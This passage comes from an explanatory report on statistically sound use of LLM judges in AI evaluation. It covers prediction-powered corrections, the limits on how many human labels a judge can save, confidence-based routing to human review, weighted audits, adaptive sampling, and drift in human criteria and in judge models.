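Fiedler recommends that anyone who shares error rates between models first check whether $J$ differs between them. This check would have clearly revealed the problem in biology, but it wouldn't have been enough on the maths questions, where the intervals for the difference in $J$ included zero. The two models were practically tied on those questions (a true difference of 0.3 points), yet the shared correction put Gemma 9 points behind with one judge and 6 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. PPI++ put Gemma about 1 point behind, and its intervals contained the true difference. A company comparing systems is therefore safer labelling some outputs from each.

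*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) offers a compromise between estimating the judge's error rates freely and treating them as known. It estimates them together with the failure rate, but restricts them to a plausible range calculated from the human labels. This adds a little bias but reduces random variation. On tests with toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and similar methods.

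Shen and colleagues also show that fixing the rates at assumed values is risky, because more data shrinks the random error but never removes the bias from a wrong assumption. When failures are rare, the false alarm rate matters most. If 5% of outputs are bad, a one-point mistake about how often the judge flags good outputs causes as much error as a 19-point mistake about how often it catches bad ones.

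### Why the savings are limited

In the refund example, the judge made 300 labels worth about 425. Scoring a million more chats would raise that only to about 430. The limit depends on $\rho$, the correlation between automated and human scores. With unlimited automated scores, the best possible gain is

$$\frac{\text{labels needed without the judge}}{\text{labels needed with it}} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

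For the refund judge, $\rho^2$ is 0.30, so the gain is at most 1.43.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that $\rho^2$ can't exceed one half when the judge is no better at judging than the evaluated model is at its task. A correction can then reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half, however many outputs the judge scores. This condition usually holds when a developer has just trained a model stronger than any available judge.

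The reason comes down to comparing two error rates. Let $b$ be the share of outputs that people pass, so that the human scores have variance $b(1-b)$. Suppose the judge gives each output an accurate probability $x$ that a person would pass it. Among outputs with the same $x$, the human scores still vary, with variance $x(1-x)$, and the judge can't explain that part. Someone who guessed "pass" with probability $x$ would be wrong $2x(1-x)$ of the time, which is exactly twice as much. The unexplained variance is therefore half of the judge's error rate, if "error rate" means the rate for guesses like these. When that rate is at least as high as the model's failure rate, $1-b$,

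$$\frac{\text{unexplained variance}}{\text{total variance}} \ge \frac{(1-b)/2}{b(1-b)} = \frac{1}{2b} \ge \frac{1}{2}$$

If a model fails 5% of the time and the judge is wrong 5% of the time, the judge makes as many mistakes as there are failures to find.

When a judge gives only "pass" or "fail", the theorem applies only if the judge's agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the model's pass rate. The proof also assumes that people label a simple random sample and that the corrected estimate is unbiased. Shen and colleagues' method gives a biased estimate, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

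A more accurate judge can save more labels. If it makes $\varepsilon$ times as many mistakes as the model, the maximum gain is $2/\varepsilon$. Saving 90% of the labels would therefore require a judge that makes at most a fifth as many mistakes as the model. That is conceivable where checking the work is much easier than doing it, or where an old, strong model grades a cheap one. The actual gain can be far below the maximum. The refund judge is wrong on 17% of chats and the agent fails on 28%, so the maximum gain is 3.3, but the actual gain is 1.4.

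High agreement between a judge and people doesn't guarantee that the company will need fewer human labels. If people pass 95% of chats and the judge passes a random 95%, they agree on 90.5% of chats, but the company would need just as many labels as it would without the judge.

Dorner and colleagues found gains below two in almost all their experiments with 2024 models. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the overall gain reached two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. They also looked at MMLU's 57 subjects separately, in case a judge was unusually strong in some of them. When Claude judged the slightly weaker GPT-4, the gain exceeded two in only six subjects. In the earlier studies they review, the effective number of labels rarely rose by more than 50%.

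They also found that uncorrected judges can be most misleading about the best models. Suppose a judge's own answers serve as the answer key, and several new models correctly answer every question the judge does, plus others. Each additional correct answer differs from the key and counts as a mistake, so the best model ranks last. In this case, a correction could reduce the number of human labels needed by at most 11%.

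### Planning the number of labels

Kim's two-stage design uses the same relationship to decide in advance how many labels to collect. In the first stage, the judge scores all $N$ items. In the second, people score a random $n$ of them. The investigator starts from $n^*$, the number of human labels the study would need without a judge, and chooses $n$ and $N$ to give the same precision. For an average, Kim's formula simplifies to

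$$\frac{1}{n^*} = \frac{1-\rho^2}{n} + \frac{\rho^2}{N}$$

Suppose a study would need 200 human labels without an automated judge, and $\rho^2$ is 0.70. If the judge scores 2,000 items, the study needs only 65 labels. If the judge scores 400, it needs 93. However many items the judge scores, the number of human labels can't fall below $n^*(1-\rho^2)$, which is 60 here. With the refund judge, the company needs about 212 human labels to match the precision of 300 labels alone, and that number would hardly change if it had a million chats instead of 10,000.

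A value of 0.70 is optimistic for a new model. Dorner and colleagues' result implies that a judge grading pass-or-fail outputs can reach 0.70 only if it makes at most 60% as many mistakes as the model it grades.

The design also depends on a pilot study to estimate $\rho^2$, and a small pilot can be far off. For roughly bell-shaped scores, a pilot estimate of 0.70 from 30 items is compatible with a true value from about 0.47 to 0.85. If the true value is 0.47, the planned 65 labels are worth about 120 instead of 200. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value, which here means collecting about 112 labels.

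In an example from Amazon, *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Divekar, 2026) estimated the share of relevant products among the top four search results. With human labels for 30 searches, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments of 60,000 searches cut it to 3.50, about what 48 human-labelled searches would have achieved alone. The gain levelled off at around 100 automated scores per human label, so judging 3,000 searches would have worked almost as well at a twentieth of the automated scoring cost.

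These figures are uncertain. The full account, *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026), gives 3.50 in one place, but one of its tables gives 4.45 for what seems to be the same setup, which would mean no gain. Divekar and Majumder also used the method to choose between three versions of a live search engine, with 100 labelled searches and two hours of expert work. A trial with real customers confirmed that the chosen version was best, and daily sales rose by about 4%. The result is encouraging, but a random choice would have had a one in three chance of being right.

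### What happens to each item's score?

Correcting the average does not change individual verdicts. In the refund example, the judge is wrong on about 1,700 of the unread chats, but the 300 labels identify only the 51 errors in the chats people read.

With numerical scores, the company could add the average correction to every item. This helps when most of the bias is the same for every item. In Sunkavalli's study of Brazilian essays, adding 189 points to every score from the overly strict Claude Sonnet 4.6 would reduce its typical error from about 240 points to 150. But pupils whose essays the judge had scored correctly would now get 189 points too many, and the company could not tell from the correction which pupils they were.

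Estimating the correction separately for each slice helps show where the judge is failing. In the earlier example, where the judge wrongly passes 40% of Spanish chats, a single correction lowers the overall pass rate by 2 points without showing that the bias is in Spanish. Separate corrections lower the Spanish pass rate by 40 points and leave the rate for other chats unchanged, which produces the same overall average.

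The cost is that each slice needs its own labels. The next table assumes slices of equal size in which the refund judge performs as it does overall:

| Number of slices | Margin of error in each slice, with 300 labels in total | Total labels for a margin of 5 points in every slice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±4 points | about 220 |
| 5 | ±10 points | about 1,130 |
| 20 | ±19 points | about 5,300 |

With 20 slices, a 5-point margin would mean reading half of all the chats. A 10-point margin takes about 1,140 labels.

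If only the overall average matters, dividing the labels unevenly between slices modestly reduces the number needed. In one of Kim's examples, $\rho^2$ is 0.8 in one half of the items and 0.3 in the other. The best plan uses 94 labels, 33 in the first half and 61 in the second, while labeling both halves at the same rate takes about 101. The largest reduction Kim reports is 12.9%, and the reduction is around 2% when the two halves are more alike, at 0.6 and 0.3. Shen and colleagues found larger gains by grouping outputs by the judge's confidence. The mean squared error fell by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative they tested, mostly when labels were scarce.

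When labels are few, analysts can also use smoothing, which pulls each slice's estimate towards the overall one. This reduces random error but can hide the slice that needs attention. If the Spanish estimate gives half the weight to the Spanish labels and half to the overall estimate, a 40-point bias appears as about 21 points.

It is hard to tell whether smoothing has helped, because smoothed estimates can usually be checked only against the same small set of labels. An estimate that repeats the human average in each slice would match those labels perfectly, however noisy they were. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) calculates the size of this distortion, which makes the human average look more accurate than it is and an estimate that uses no labels look less accurate by the same amount. The paper proposes a score that corrects for this.

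Even a perfect estimate for the Spanish slice would leave 200 of its 500 chats with the wrong verdict. Smaller slices make the correction more specific to each customer, but they need more labels, and correcting a slice of one chat requires a person to read that chat.

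## Which items should be sent to people?

Few companies will pay people to read all 10,000 chats, so someone has to choose which ones they read. Routing is worthwhile if it selects more wrongly scored chats than a random sample of the same size would. This requires a signal, which is information the company has about a chat before a reviewer opens it and which tends to differ between right and wrong scores.

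### Six signals and what they miss

| Signal | An error it could reveal | An error it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | A borderline reply that the judge could have scored either way | A padded reply that the judge passes with near certainty |
| The verdict flips when the order is swapped | An answer that won because it came first | An answer that won because it was longer |
| Several judges disagree | One judge's preference for its own model family | A preference that all the judges share |
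| Unusual input | A Spanish chat, misread by a judge tuned on English ones | A long apology in ordinary English |
| Score close to a threshold | A slightly harsh score that costs a pupil a performance level | An essay that got 0 and deserved 6 |
| Complaint | A good essay with a low score | A poor essay with a high score |

The value of confidence depends heavily on how the company measures it. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, compared several measures using four open models as judges and three benchmarks of answer pairs. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the judges stated their confidence as a number, AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.50, so using that number to pick items for human review would be no better than picking them at random. The probability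 that the model assigned to its own verdict did better, at 0.66 to 0.80.

For comparisons between two answers, swapping the order gives a slightly better signal. Let $\bar p$ be the probability that the judge prefers answer A, averaged over the two orders. The uncertainty score in *SCOPE* is the entropy of that average:

$$s = -\left[\bar p \ln \bar p + (1-\bar p)\ln(1-\bar p)\right]$$

The score $s$ is highest, at 0.69, when $\bar p$, the judge's average probability of preferring A across the two orders, is one half. Suppose a judge prefers A with 95% probability when A comes first and 15% when it comes second. Each verdict looks confident by itself, but $\bar p$ is 0.55 and $s$ is 0.688, so the pair goes to a person. If the judge prefers A because it is longer, the probability might be 95% in both orders. Then $s$ is only 0.20, and the pair does not go to a person. The AUROC of this score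 was 0.69 to 0.82.

Sending people the items on which judges disagree can catch more kinds of bias, provided the judges differ. A judge from another company may not share the first judge's bias toward its own model family's outputs. But in the Singapore study of programming feedback, about a quarter of the invalid comments were missed by all 14 judges, so this rule would never have sent them to a person.

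Texas treated unusual inputs as a reason for human review, sending responses with many unfamiliar words to expert scorers. The same reasoning applies to LLM judges. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) lists among the main risks of deployed systems that users phrase requests in ways the developers' test cases didn't anticipate. A judge validated on those test cases may be less accurate on such requests. However, a bias towards length or a polite tone also affects ordinary items, which this signal doesn't flag.

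An item's closeness to a threshold shows whether a small error would matter, but not how likely an error is. If 6 out of 10 is a pass, a one-point error on a chat that scored 6 may change the outcome, while the same error on a 9 changes nothing. A large error can move an item away from the threshold it belongs near, so a review of borderline scores would miss it. Texas's automatic rescoring of essays within a point of the next level would do nothing for a pupil whose score was six points too low.

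Complaints are the only one of the six signals that can come from outside the grading system. Commey warns that when a developer changes a prompt, any new faults can go unnoticed until users report them. But complaints are one-sided. Pupils contest low scores but not high ones. With refund chats, complaints can reveal the opposite error. A customer who complains about bad service may lead the company to a chat that the judge wrongly passed, but nobody complains that a good chat failed. Complaints also depend on who has the time, money and confidence to object.

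### How "Trust or Escalate" works

Each of these signals needs a cut-off, and a company that picks one by feel doesn't know how many errors it is accepting. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a judge that compares two answers and either gives a verdict or abstains. The paper shows how to set the cut-off so that the verdicts the judge does give meet a chosen level of agreement with people.

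The first is to estimate confidence by simulating several human annotators, so that the judge is less confident when people would disagree. The judge receives the same pair of answers five times, each time with five example preferences from a different simulated annotator, and predicts which answer that annotator would choose. If the five predicted probabilities for answer A are 0.9, 0.8, 0.95, 0.4 and 0.7, the verdict is A with an average confidence of 0.75. With GPT-4 as the judge on one chat benchmark, this cut the typical gap between confidence and actual agreement from about 22 points to 10.

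In the second step, people label a calibration set of about 500 pairs. The algorithm starts with a very high confidence threshold and lowers it gradually. At each threshold it counts the accepted pairs, $n$, and those on which the judge disagrees with people, $k$. It then calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate, the largest rate $R$ at which so few disagreements would still occur with probability $\delta$:

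$$R^+ = \sup\{R : P(\text{Binomial}(n, R) \le k) \ge \delta\}$$

The search stops when this limit exceeds the permitted disagreement rate, $\alpha$, and keeps the last threshold that passed. Here is an invented example with $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both at 10%:

| Confidence threshold | Pairs accepted | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 5 | 5.0% | 9.1% |
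| 0.90 | 180 | 12 | 6.7% | 9.7% |
| 0.85 | 250 | 20 | 8.0% | 10.7% |

The algorithm would keep 0.90. At 0.85 the observed rate is still below 10%, but the true rate might not be.

The third step applies the threshold to new pairs, starting with a cheap model. A pair goes to a more expensive model only if the cheap one isn't confident enough. Each model has its own threshold, calibrated on the pairs that the earlier models declined, and the permitted failure probability $\delta$ is split equally between the models. If the last model isn't confident enough either, the pair stays unscored. Jung and colleagues escalated from Mistral 7B to GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and used people only to provide the calibration labels, but a company could also send people the unscored pairs.

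The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of calibration set,

$$P(\text{judge agrees with people} \mid \text{judge gives a verdict}) \ge 1-\alpha$$

To test it, Jung and colleagues randomly split each dataset 1,000 times. They set $\delta$ to 10%, so the target should hold in at least 900 runs.

| | Reddit summaries (TL;DR) | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Target agreement | 90% | 85% |
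| Pairs that received a verdict | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Runs that met the target | 90.8% | 91.0% |
| Runs that met it when GPT-4 judged every pair | 0% | 0% |

On Chatbot Arena, a set of real conversations with chatbots, coverage rose to 79.1% with a target of 80%, and the two cheaper models gave 88% of the verdicts. The safety margin in the second step was essential. When Jung and colleagues left it out, using GPT-4 alone and accepting the lowest threshold with an observed disagreement rate below 10%, the verdicts on the summaries met the target in only 47.5% of runs.

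This is good evidence that the method achieves the promised level of agreement, but it leaves many pairs for people to review. At 90% agreement on the summaries, the models give no verdict on 44% of pairs, so a company with 10,000 pairs would need people to read about 4,400. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and better ones should abstain less often.

The guarantee also covers only the average over accepted pairs, so the judge could get every pair in a small subset wrong without violating it. Jung and colleagues found that differences in length between the two answers were about the same in accepted and declined pairs. They take this as reassurance that the judge wasn't abstaining for superficial reasons. But it also means the judge didn't abstain more on pairs with large length differences, where a length bias would do the most damage.

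The automated evaluator tended to abstain on more subjective pairs. Three to five people labelled each of 600 Chatbot Arena pairs, and on average 90% of them chose the majority answer for pairs the evaluator accepted, compared with 82% for pairs it declined. A company that sends declined pairs to people should therefore plan for more than one reader per pair.

The proof assumes that the calibration pairs come from the same source as the new ones. Jung and colleagues broke this assumption by calibrating on answers from some models and testing on answers from others. At the 85% target, the method still succeeded in 91% of runs, though coverage fell to 55.4%. That is encouraging for a company about to evaluate a new model, but it is little evidence of how the method would perform after a change of language or subject.

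### What later methods added

*SCOPE* replaces the simulated annotators with the order-swap score and uses a less cautious rule for the threshold. Among $n$ accepted calibration pairs with $k$ errors, it requires

$$\frac{k+1}{n} \le \alpha$$

The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next pair is an error. In the invented table, the 0.85 threshold now passes, because 21/250 is 8.4%. But the guarantee is weaker. The error rate is at most 10% on average over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn, whereas Jung and colleagues' rule makes it unlikely that the set actually drawn will lead to an error rate above the limit.

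In the experiments, the error rate averaged 9.7% to 9.9% at a 10% target, so many individual runs probably exceeded the target. Coverage on MT-Bench ranged from 25% of pairs for the smallest judge to 54% for the largest, Llama 3.1 70B. On the easier RewardBench, one judge reached 98%. The method needs the model's probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide, and it handles only comparisons between two answers.

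These figures give a rough estimate of how efficient routing is. With both orders averaged, Llama 3.1 70B is wrong on 233 of every 1,000 MT-Bench pairs. It would keep 543 of the 1,000 pairs, including about 53 errors, and send the other 457 to people, including about 180 errors. People would read just under half of the pairs and find just over three-quarters of the errors.

Some uncertain verdicts may only need more information. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had judges assess whether single factual answers were correct. If a verdict is too uncertain, the judge searches the web and tries again. If the new verdict is still too uncertain, the judge flags the answer for a person. With errors limited to 20%, a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters accepted about 45% of answers to trivia questions before any search. The experiments left out the flagged answers,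 so no one reviewed them. The guarantee on the error limit holds for thresholds fixed in advance, but the method tries many pairs of thresholds and keeps the one with the best coverage. This weakens the guarantee slightly, so the paper includes a stricter version with a Bonferroni correction.

All of these methods work best when higher confidence means fewer errors, and that relationship weakens when a judge has to pick the best of many answers. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared agreement rates at 20 confidence thresholds and counted how often a stricter threshold gave lower agreement. For Qwen2.5 72B on the summaries, this happened in 14% of comparisons with 5 candidates and 34% with 20. A rate of 50% would mean that confidence was uninformative. When the judge instead made a shortlist first and then chose from it or abstained,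 the rates fell to 8% or less. If the shortlist contains the best answer 95% of the time and the final choice is right 95% of the time, the combined guarantee is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%.

*Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) extends the approach to several judges, which may help with biases they don't share.

### Why routed items can't serve as an audit

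Suppose the refund judge has misscored 1,000 of the 10,000 chats. The company sends the 1,000 verdicts with the lowest confidence to people, who find and correct 350 errors. A random 1,000 would have contained only about 100 errors, so routing by confidence worked well. But 650 errors remain among the other 9,000 chats, and the judge's confidence was higher for every one of them than for the chats that people read.

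Someone who treats the routed chats as an audit will conclude that 35% of all verdicts are wrong, when only 10% are. Reading more of the least confident chats doesn't fix this, because the company chose them for being likely to have wrong verdicts. The company also can't assume that the unread chats are fine. Their error rate is 7.2%, and the company can't estimate that rate from the routed sample.

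Reading a random sample of the other chats as well solves this. Suppose people read 500 of the 9,000 and find 36 errors. Each chat they read represents 9,000/500 = 18 chats, so the 36 errors represent about 36 × 18 = 648. Adding the 350 gives an estimated 998 errors in 10,000 chats, or about 10%.

In general, an item with probability $\pi_i$ of selection counts $1/\pi_i$ times. Let $m_i$ be 1 if the verdict is wrong and 0 otherwise. The estimated error rate is

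$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in \text{read}} \frac{m_i}{\pi_i} = \frac{350 \times 1 + 36 \times 18}{10{,}000} = 9.98\%$$

Each routed chat counts once because it was certain to be read. Kim traces this weighting to Horvitz and Thompson in 1952. Pooling the two samples without weights would give 386 errors in 1,500 readings, or 26%, which is not the error rate for either the routed chats or the whole set.

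The estimate has a margin of error of about 2 points, all of it from the 500 randomly chosen chats. A purely random audit of 1,500 chats would have a margin of 1.4 points but would correct only about 150 verdicts, compared with 386 under the mixed plan. For most companies, the mixed plan is the better use of the same 1,500 readings.

The 36 errors are also the company's only examples of its judge being confident and wrong. If the judge is wrong on 40% of the 500 Spanish chats, as in the earlier example, and is confident about all of them, about 11 of the 36 errors will be in Spanish. That is nearly a third of the errors, though Spanish chats make up only a twentieth of the chats. The company could then send all 500 Spanish chats to people and find 200 errors, a higher error rate than in the low-confidence chats.

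### Choosing labels adaptively

The mixed plan decides in advance which items people will read. Adaptive label collection uses the automated scores, or the human labels collected so far, to choose the most informative items. Most recent experiments aim to measure how reliable a judge is, or to rank models, with fewer labels than random sampling needs. They don't try to correct individual scores.

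In the NeurIPS 2025 study *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, Unell, Dullerud and colleagues compared random selection with methods such as choosing the items on which several models disagree most, choosing items that differ as much as possible from one another, and sampling from clusters of similar items. On four sets of texts, they used these methods to estimate the intraclass correlation, which measures how closely the judge's scores match human ones. The best-case improvement in precision over random selection was 41% according to the abstract and 31%, for small numbers of labels, according to the poster.

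Cluster sampling did best overall. This makes sense because a sample for measuring average reliability should resemble the whole set, and the items that cause the most disagreement do not. The best items to route to human review are therefore often poor ones for measuring a judge's reliability. *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling* (Merlo, Marchesin et al., 2026) proposes a related approach for checking LLM judgments of search results, which samples separately from several groups instead of from the whole set.

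*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, uses other language models to choose a representative sample for people to label. The method draws 20 random subsets, calculates how well the judge agrees with the other models on each, and picks the subset whose agreement is closest to that on the whole set. Across 75 combinations of judge and scoring task, with 5 to 50 labels each, the average error was 18.7% lower than with random selection, and the method needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. In a medical example, 25 labels chosen this way were as accurate as 50 chosen at random, which would save about $1,040 if each label takes five minutes and an expert costs $500 an hour.

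The advantage is much less visible in any one evaluation. Metric Match beat random selection in only 53.8% of trials. Averaged over its four measures of reliability, the figure fell from 59% with 5 labels to 50% with 50. Presumably the method helps mainly by avoiding the occasional very unrepresentative sample. Unlike random selection, it doesn't guarantee that errors average out over repeated samples. It also assumes that the judge's agreement with other models is a good guide to its agreement with people. If all the models overrate long answers, a subset can show typical agreement between the models but an unusual amount of disagreement between people and the judge.

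Public leaderboards routinely collect labels adaptively. On a site such as Arena, visitors compare answers from two models, and the operator can pair closely matched models more often because those comparisons are the most informative. Many rankings are still uncertain. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a maths leaderboard from October 2026 on which the top model's true rank could have been anywhere from 1 to 29.

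Their method adds an LLM judge's predictions and uses the human votes to correct them, as in prediction-powered inference. It also weights each vote by the inverse of the probability that the site would show that pair of models. Without these weights, the pairs that appear most often can have too much influence, and collecting more votes doesn't remove the error. In experiments on artificial data, the method cut evaluation costs by up to 53% with no loss of precision. The 53% figure is again a best case, and the costs include running expensive models as well as collecting votes.

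Adaptive methods can also allocate judge calls instead of human labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge on a Budget* repeats the automated scoring most often for items whose scores vary most. This reduces random error efficiently but does not reduce per-item bias. If the judge gives an item nearly the same wrong score each time, that item will get very few repeat calls.

### How much should stay random?

Sargent and colleagues prove that unless the judge is perfect, a site can't let random sampling shrink to zero and still get reliable estimates at the usual rate, though a better judge reduces the amount of sampling needed. This is because an item with no chance of selection would need a weight of 1/0, so data from other items can't replace it without an assumption about how the judge behaves on that item.

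A very small random sample isn't enough either. If the company reads only 10 of the 9,000 confident chats, each error it finds counts as 900 in the estimate. It has a 47% chance of finding no errors, which would make the estimated error rate 3.5%. Finding one would make it 12.5%. Reading 100 confident chats at random gives a margin of error of nearly 5 percentage points, and reading 500 reduces it to 2.

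Oversampling the wrong items can also waste labels, even if the estimate is still statistically valid. In Kim's example of two equal groups, the best plan needs 94 labels. Taking 150 from the group that the judge predicts well and 45 from the other gives the same precision but uses 195.

When a company compares several systems, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends drawing a random set of questions and having people label every system's answer to each. If people labelled one system's uncertain answers and a random sample of another's, the difference between the two error rates would partly reflect how the company chose the answers. According to the guide, a correction from human labels is still worthwhile when truly random sampling is impossible, but evaluators should disclose how they chose the items.

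## How can review keep up when graders change and outputs get harder to check?

A company that labels 200 refund chats in January will want to keep using those labels in June. By then its reviewers may have changed their minds about what makes a good reply, and the judge may run on a different model. The agent may also get questions that nobody asked in January, or do work that reviewers can't easily check.

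### Standards that shift during the reading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched people develop their standards for judging a language model's outputs. Their tool, EvalGen, suggests criteria and writes several candidate checks for each one, either as code or as a prompt for an LLM judge. It keeps the checks that best match a person's thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades. Nine people who build products with language models each used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. In the standard task, they judged GPT-3.5 Turbo's outputs for 100 tweets. For each tweet, the model had picked out up to three well-known people or things and written a sentence about each one.

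Participants worked out many of their grading criteria while they were grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to pass those that listed mostly proper nouns. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to be consistent with earlier grades. When asked whether the final checks matched their grades, participants gave answers that ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale and averaged 3.8.

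When reviewers add a criterion, they have usually noticed something the rubric missed. Loosening a criterion to suit the outputs is riskier. If a reviewer relaxes the rubric while reading system A's replies and then applies it to system B's, the rubric will allow for A's habits but not B's.

The study is small, and its participants were mostly grading someone else's task, so they had little reason to hold firm views. People who have enforced a refund policy for years would probably change their criteria less. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle the criteria, because they depend on the outputs, and new outputs keep arriving. That's plausible, but they didn't follow anyone long enough to test it.

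Changes in how people grade aren't always improvements. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes people who evaluated chatbot answers over several rounds. They became more familiar with the criteria without clearly becoming more accurate, and they tended to base their trust in an answer on how many references it had rather than on whether the references were real.

An audit can be misleading if the reviewer's criteria drift as she reads. Suppose she has labelled 80 of 200 chats when she decides that a reply must mention the refund deadline, and she has already passed eight chats that don't mention it. If she leaves those labels unchanged, a judge that applies the final rubric correctly will disagree with all eight, which adds 4 percentage points to its apparent error rate. The remedy is to read a first batch, settle the rubric and then regrade that batch. One of the nine participants thought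 the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing any criteria.

Later tools are meant to manage this process. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, which also derives criteria from outputs, but for scores instead of pass or fail. It looks for what outputs with the same score have in common and how they differ from outputs with other scores. The resulting rules have to cover every input, which is harder than listing faults. *RubricArmor* (2026) automates the repair of a rubric. It grades the same answer under the old and new criteria, and a reviewing model approves the change only if the new criteria catch a confirmed fault without excluding valid answers. According to its instructions, a changed verdict alone doesn't prove that the repair works. People who edit a rubric by hand could also grade their labelled chats under both versions and read every chat whose verdict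 changed.

### People write the standard and a model applies it

People can decide what a good answer contains, and a model can then look for it in thousands of answers. Several large benchmarks already work partly like this. According to *RubricCraft* (2026), physicians wrote the criteria in the medical benchmark HealthBench, and researchers helped write the rubrics for their own papers in PaperBench, which tests whether AI agents can replicate research.

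*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) describes a tool for writing such standards. A nugget is one piece of information that an answer should contain or avoid. The workflow has three phases.

In the first, creation, an expert reads answers from several systems, in random order and without the systems' names. The expert highlights a passage or types a note, such as "rise in criminal activity due to avocado popularity", and marks it as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid. A model then rewrites the note as a question that makes sense by itself, in this case "How has global demand for avocados contributed to crime in Mexico?" The expert can edit the wording, but the model may not propose its own nuggets.

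In the second phase, calibration, the model searches the answers for the nugget and shows the expert each match with a quotation and a grade from 1 to 5. A nugget worded too narrowly will match nothing, while one worded too broadly will match every answer and won't separate good systems from bad ones. The expert rewords the nugget until the matches fit what he or she had in mind.

In the third phase, analysis, the model grades every answer on every nugget. The expert inspects the resulting ranking, and changes the weights or isolates single nuggets to see their effect. The expert should also check that answers from low-ranked systems really lack useful information, because the nugget list may have missed some.

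The order of the steps should reduce automation bias, since the expert forms an opinion before seeing the model's. It also makes errors easier to trace. In the refund example, a reviewer could see that a chat failed because the judge didn't find the deadline, and could check the chat for it in seconds. But Dietz presents a prototype and reports no experiment, so we don't know how much bias the workflow removes. The third phase may even add some, because an expert who adjusts the weights until the ranking looks right is fitting the standard to what they expected. The expert should test the final weights on answers that weren't used to choose them.

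The nearest evidence comes from studies with other designs. Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system that chooses its criteria without human help. On 100 product descriptions, 49 of them bad, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad ones and SPADE's nine caught 49%. Both sets wrongly failed 39% of the good descriptions. On summaries of medical calls, the two systems performed the same, each catching a third of the bad ones. Human choice of criteria therefore seems to have helped in one case out of two. Even that result may overstate the benefit, because the researchers both chose EvalGen's criteria and graded the outputs.

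Explicit criteria, even ones written by a model, can make judges more consistent, though a consistent judge can still be wrong. When Feng and colleagues had judges write their own rubric before comparing answers, the rate at which verdicts changed with the order of the answers fell by 16.1%.

A model may also apply a criterion badly. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 HealthBench conversations and reversed the meaning of the criterion while keeping the answer the same. The judge's verdict should then have reversed, but it did so for only 16.8% of the pairs with Gemma and 32.2% with Llama.

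These figures probably exaggerate the problem. If "advises seeing a doctor" becomes "advises against seeing a doctor", an answer that mentions no doctor fails both, so the judge's verdict should stay the same. The reversed criteria may also contain mistakes because a small model wrote them, although the researchers looked through them by hand. Still, such cases seem unlikely to explain most of the unchanged verdicts. Anyone who uses human-written criteria should therefore test a few reversed ones, choosing pairs in which exactly one version must be true of any answer.

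### When do human labels expire?

A label on an old chat can remain correct for years while becoming useless as evidence about the current grader. What the company has to replace depends on what changed:

| What changed | The old human labels | What the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's model or prompt | Still correct | The new judge's verdicts on the labelled chats |
| The agent | Correct, but only for the old agent's replies | Labels on the new agent's replies |
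| The customers' questions | Correct, but only for the old questions | Labels on chats with the new questions |
| The refund policy or rubric | Wrong wherever the change matters | New labels on the affected chats |

A new judge requires the least review because nobody has to read anything until the verdicts change. The effect of a new agent on the judge's accuracy is easy to underestimate. In Fiedler's biology comparison, the same judge was far worse at grading one model's answers than another's, so a judge's error rate on the old agent is weak evidence of its error rate on the new one.

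The company can cover all four cases with a fixed reference set, a fresh random sample and a few hidden repeats.

The fixed reference set consists of stored chats with careful human labels. Because the chats never change, any change in their automated scores comes from the judge. Suppose the judge passed 80% of chats in May and 74% in June, after the provider updated its model. The company has the new judge rescore 500 stored chats. The new judge fails 35 that the old one passed and passes 10 that the old one failed, so the pass rate on these chats drops by 5 points (25 of 500), with a margin of error of about 2.6 points. Most of the 6-point fall between May and June therefore probably came from the judge. The remaining point is too small to distinguish from random variation.

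The human labels show whether the stricter judge is also better. If people failed 28 of the 35 new fails and passed 4 of the 10 new passes, the update corrected 32 verdicts and introduced 13 errors. The company should keep the new judge, review the 13 errors, and avoid comparing June's pass rate with May's.

*Who Drifted* (2026) studies how to tell a change in the judge from a change in the system. It tests its method by altering the judge in two ways. One replaces the judge's model with a smaller one. The other keeps the model but instructs it to be strict and to choose the lower score when unsure between two adjacent ones. A company could make either change without the people who read the scores knowing.

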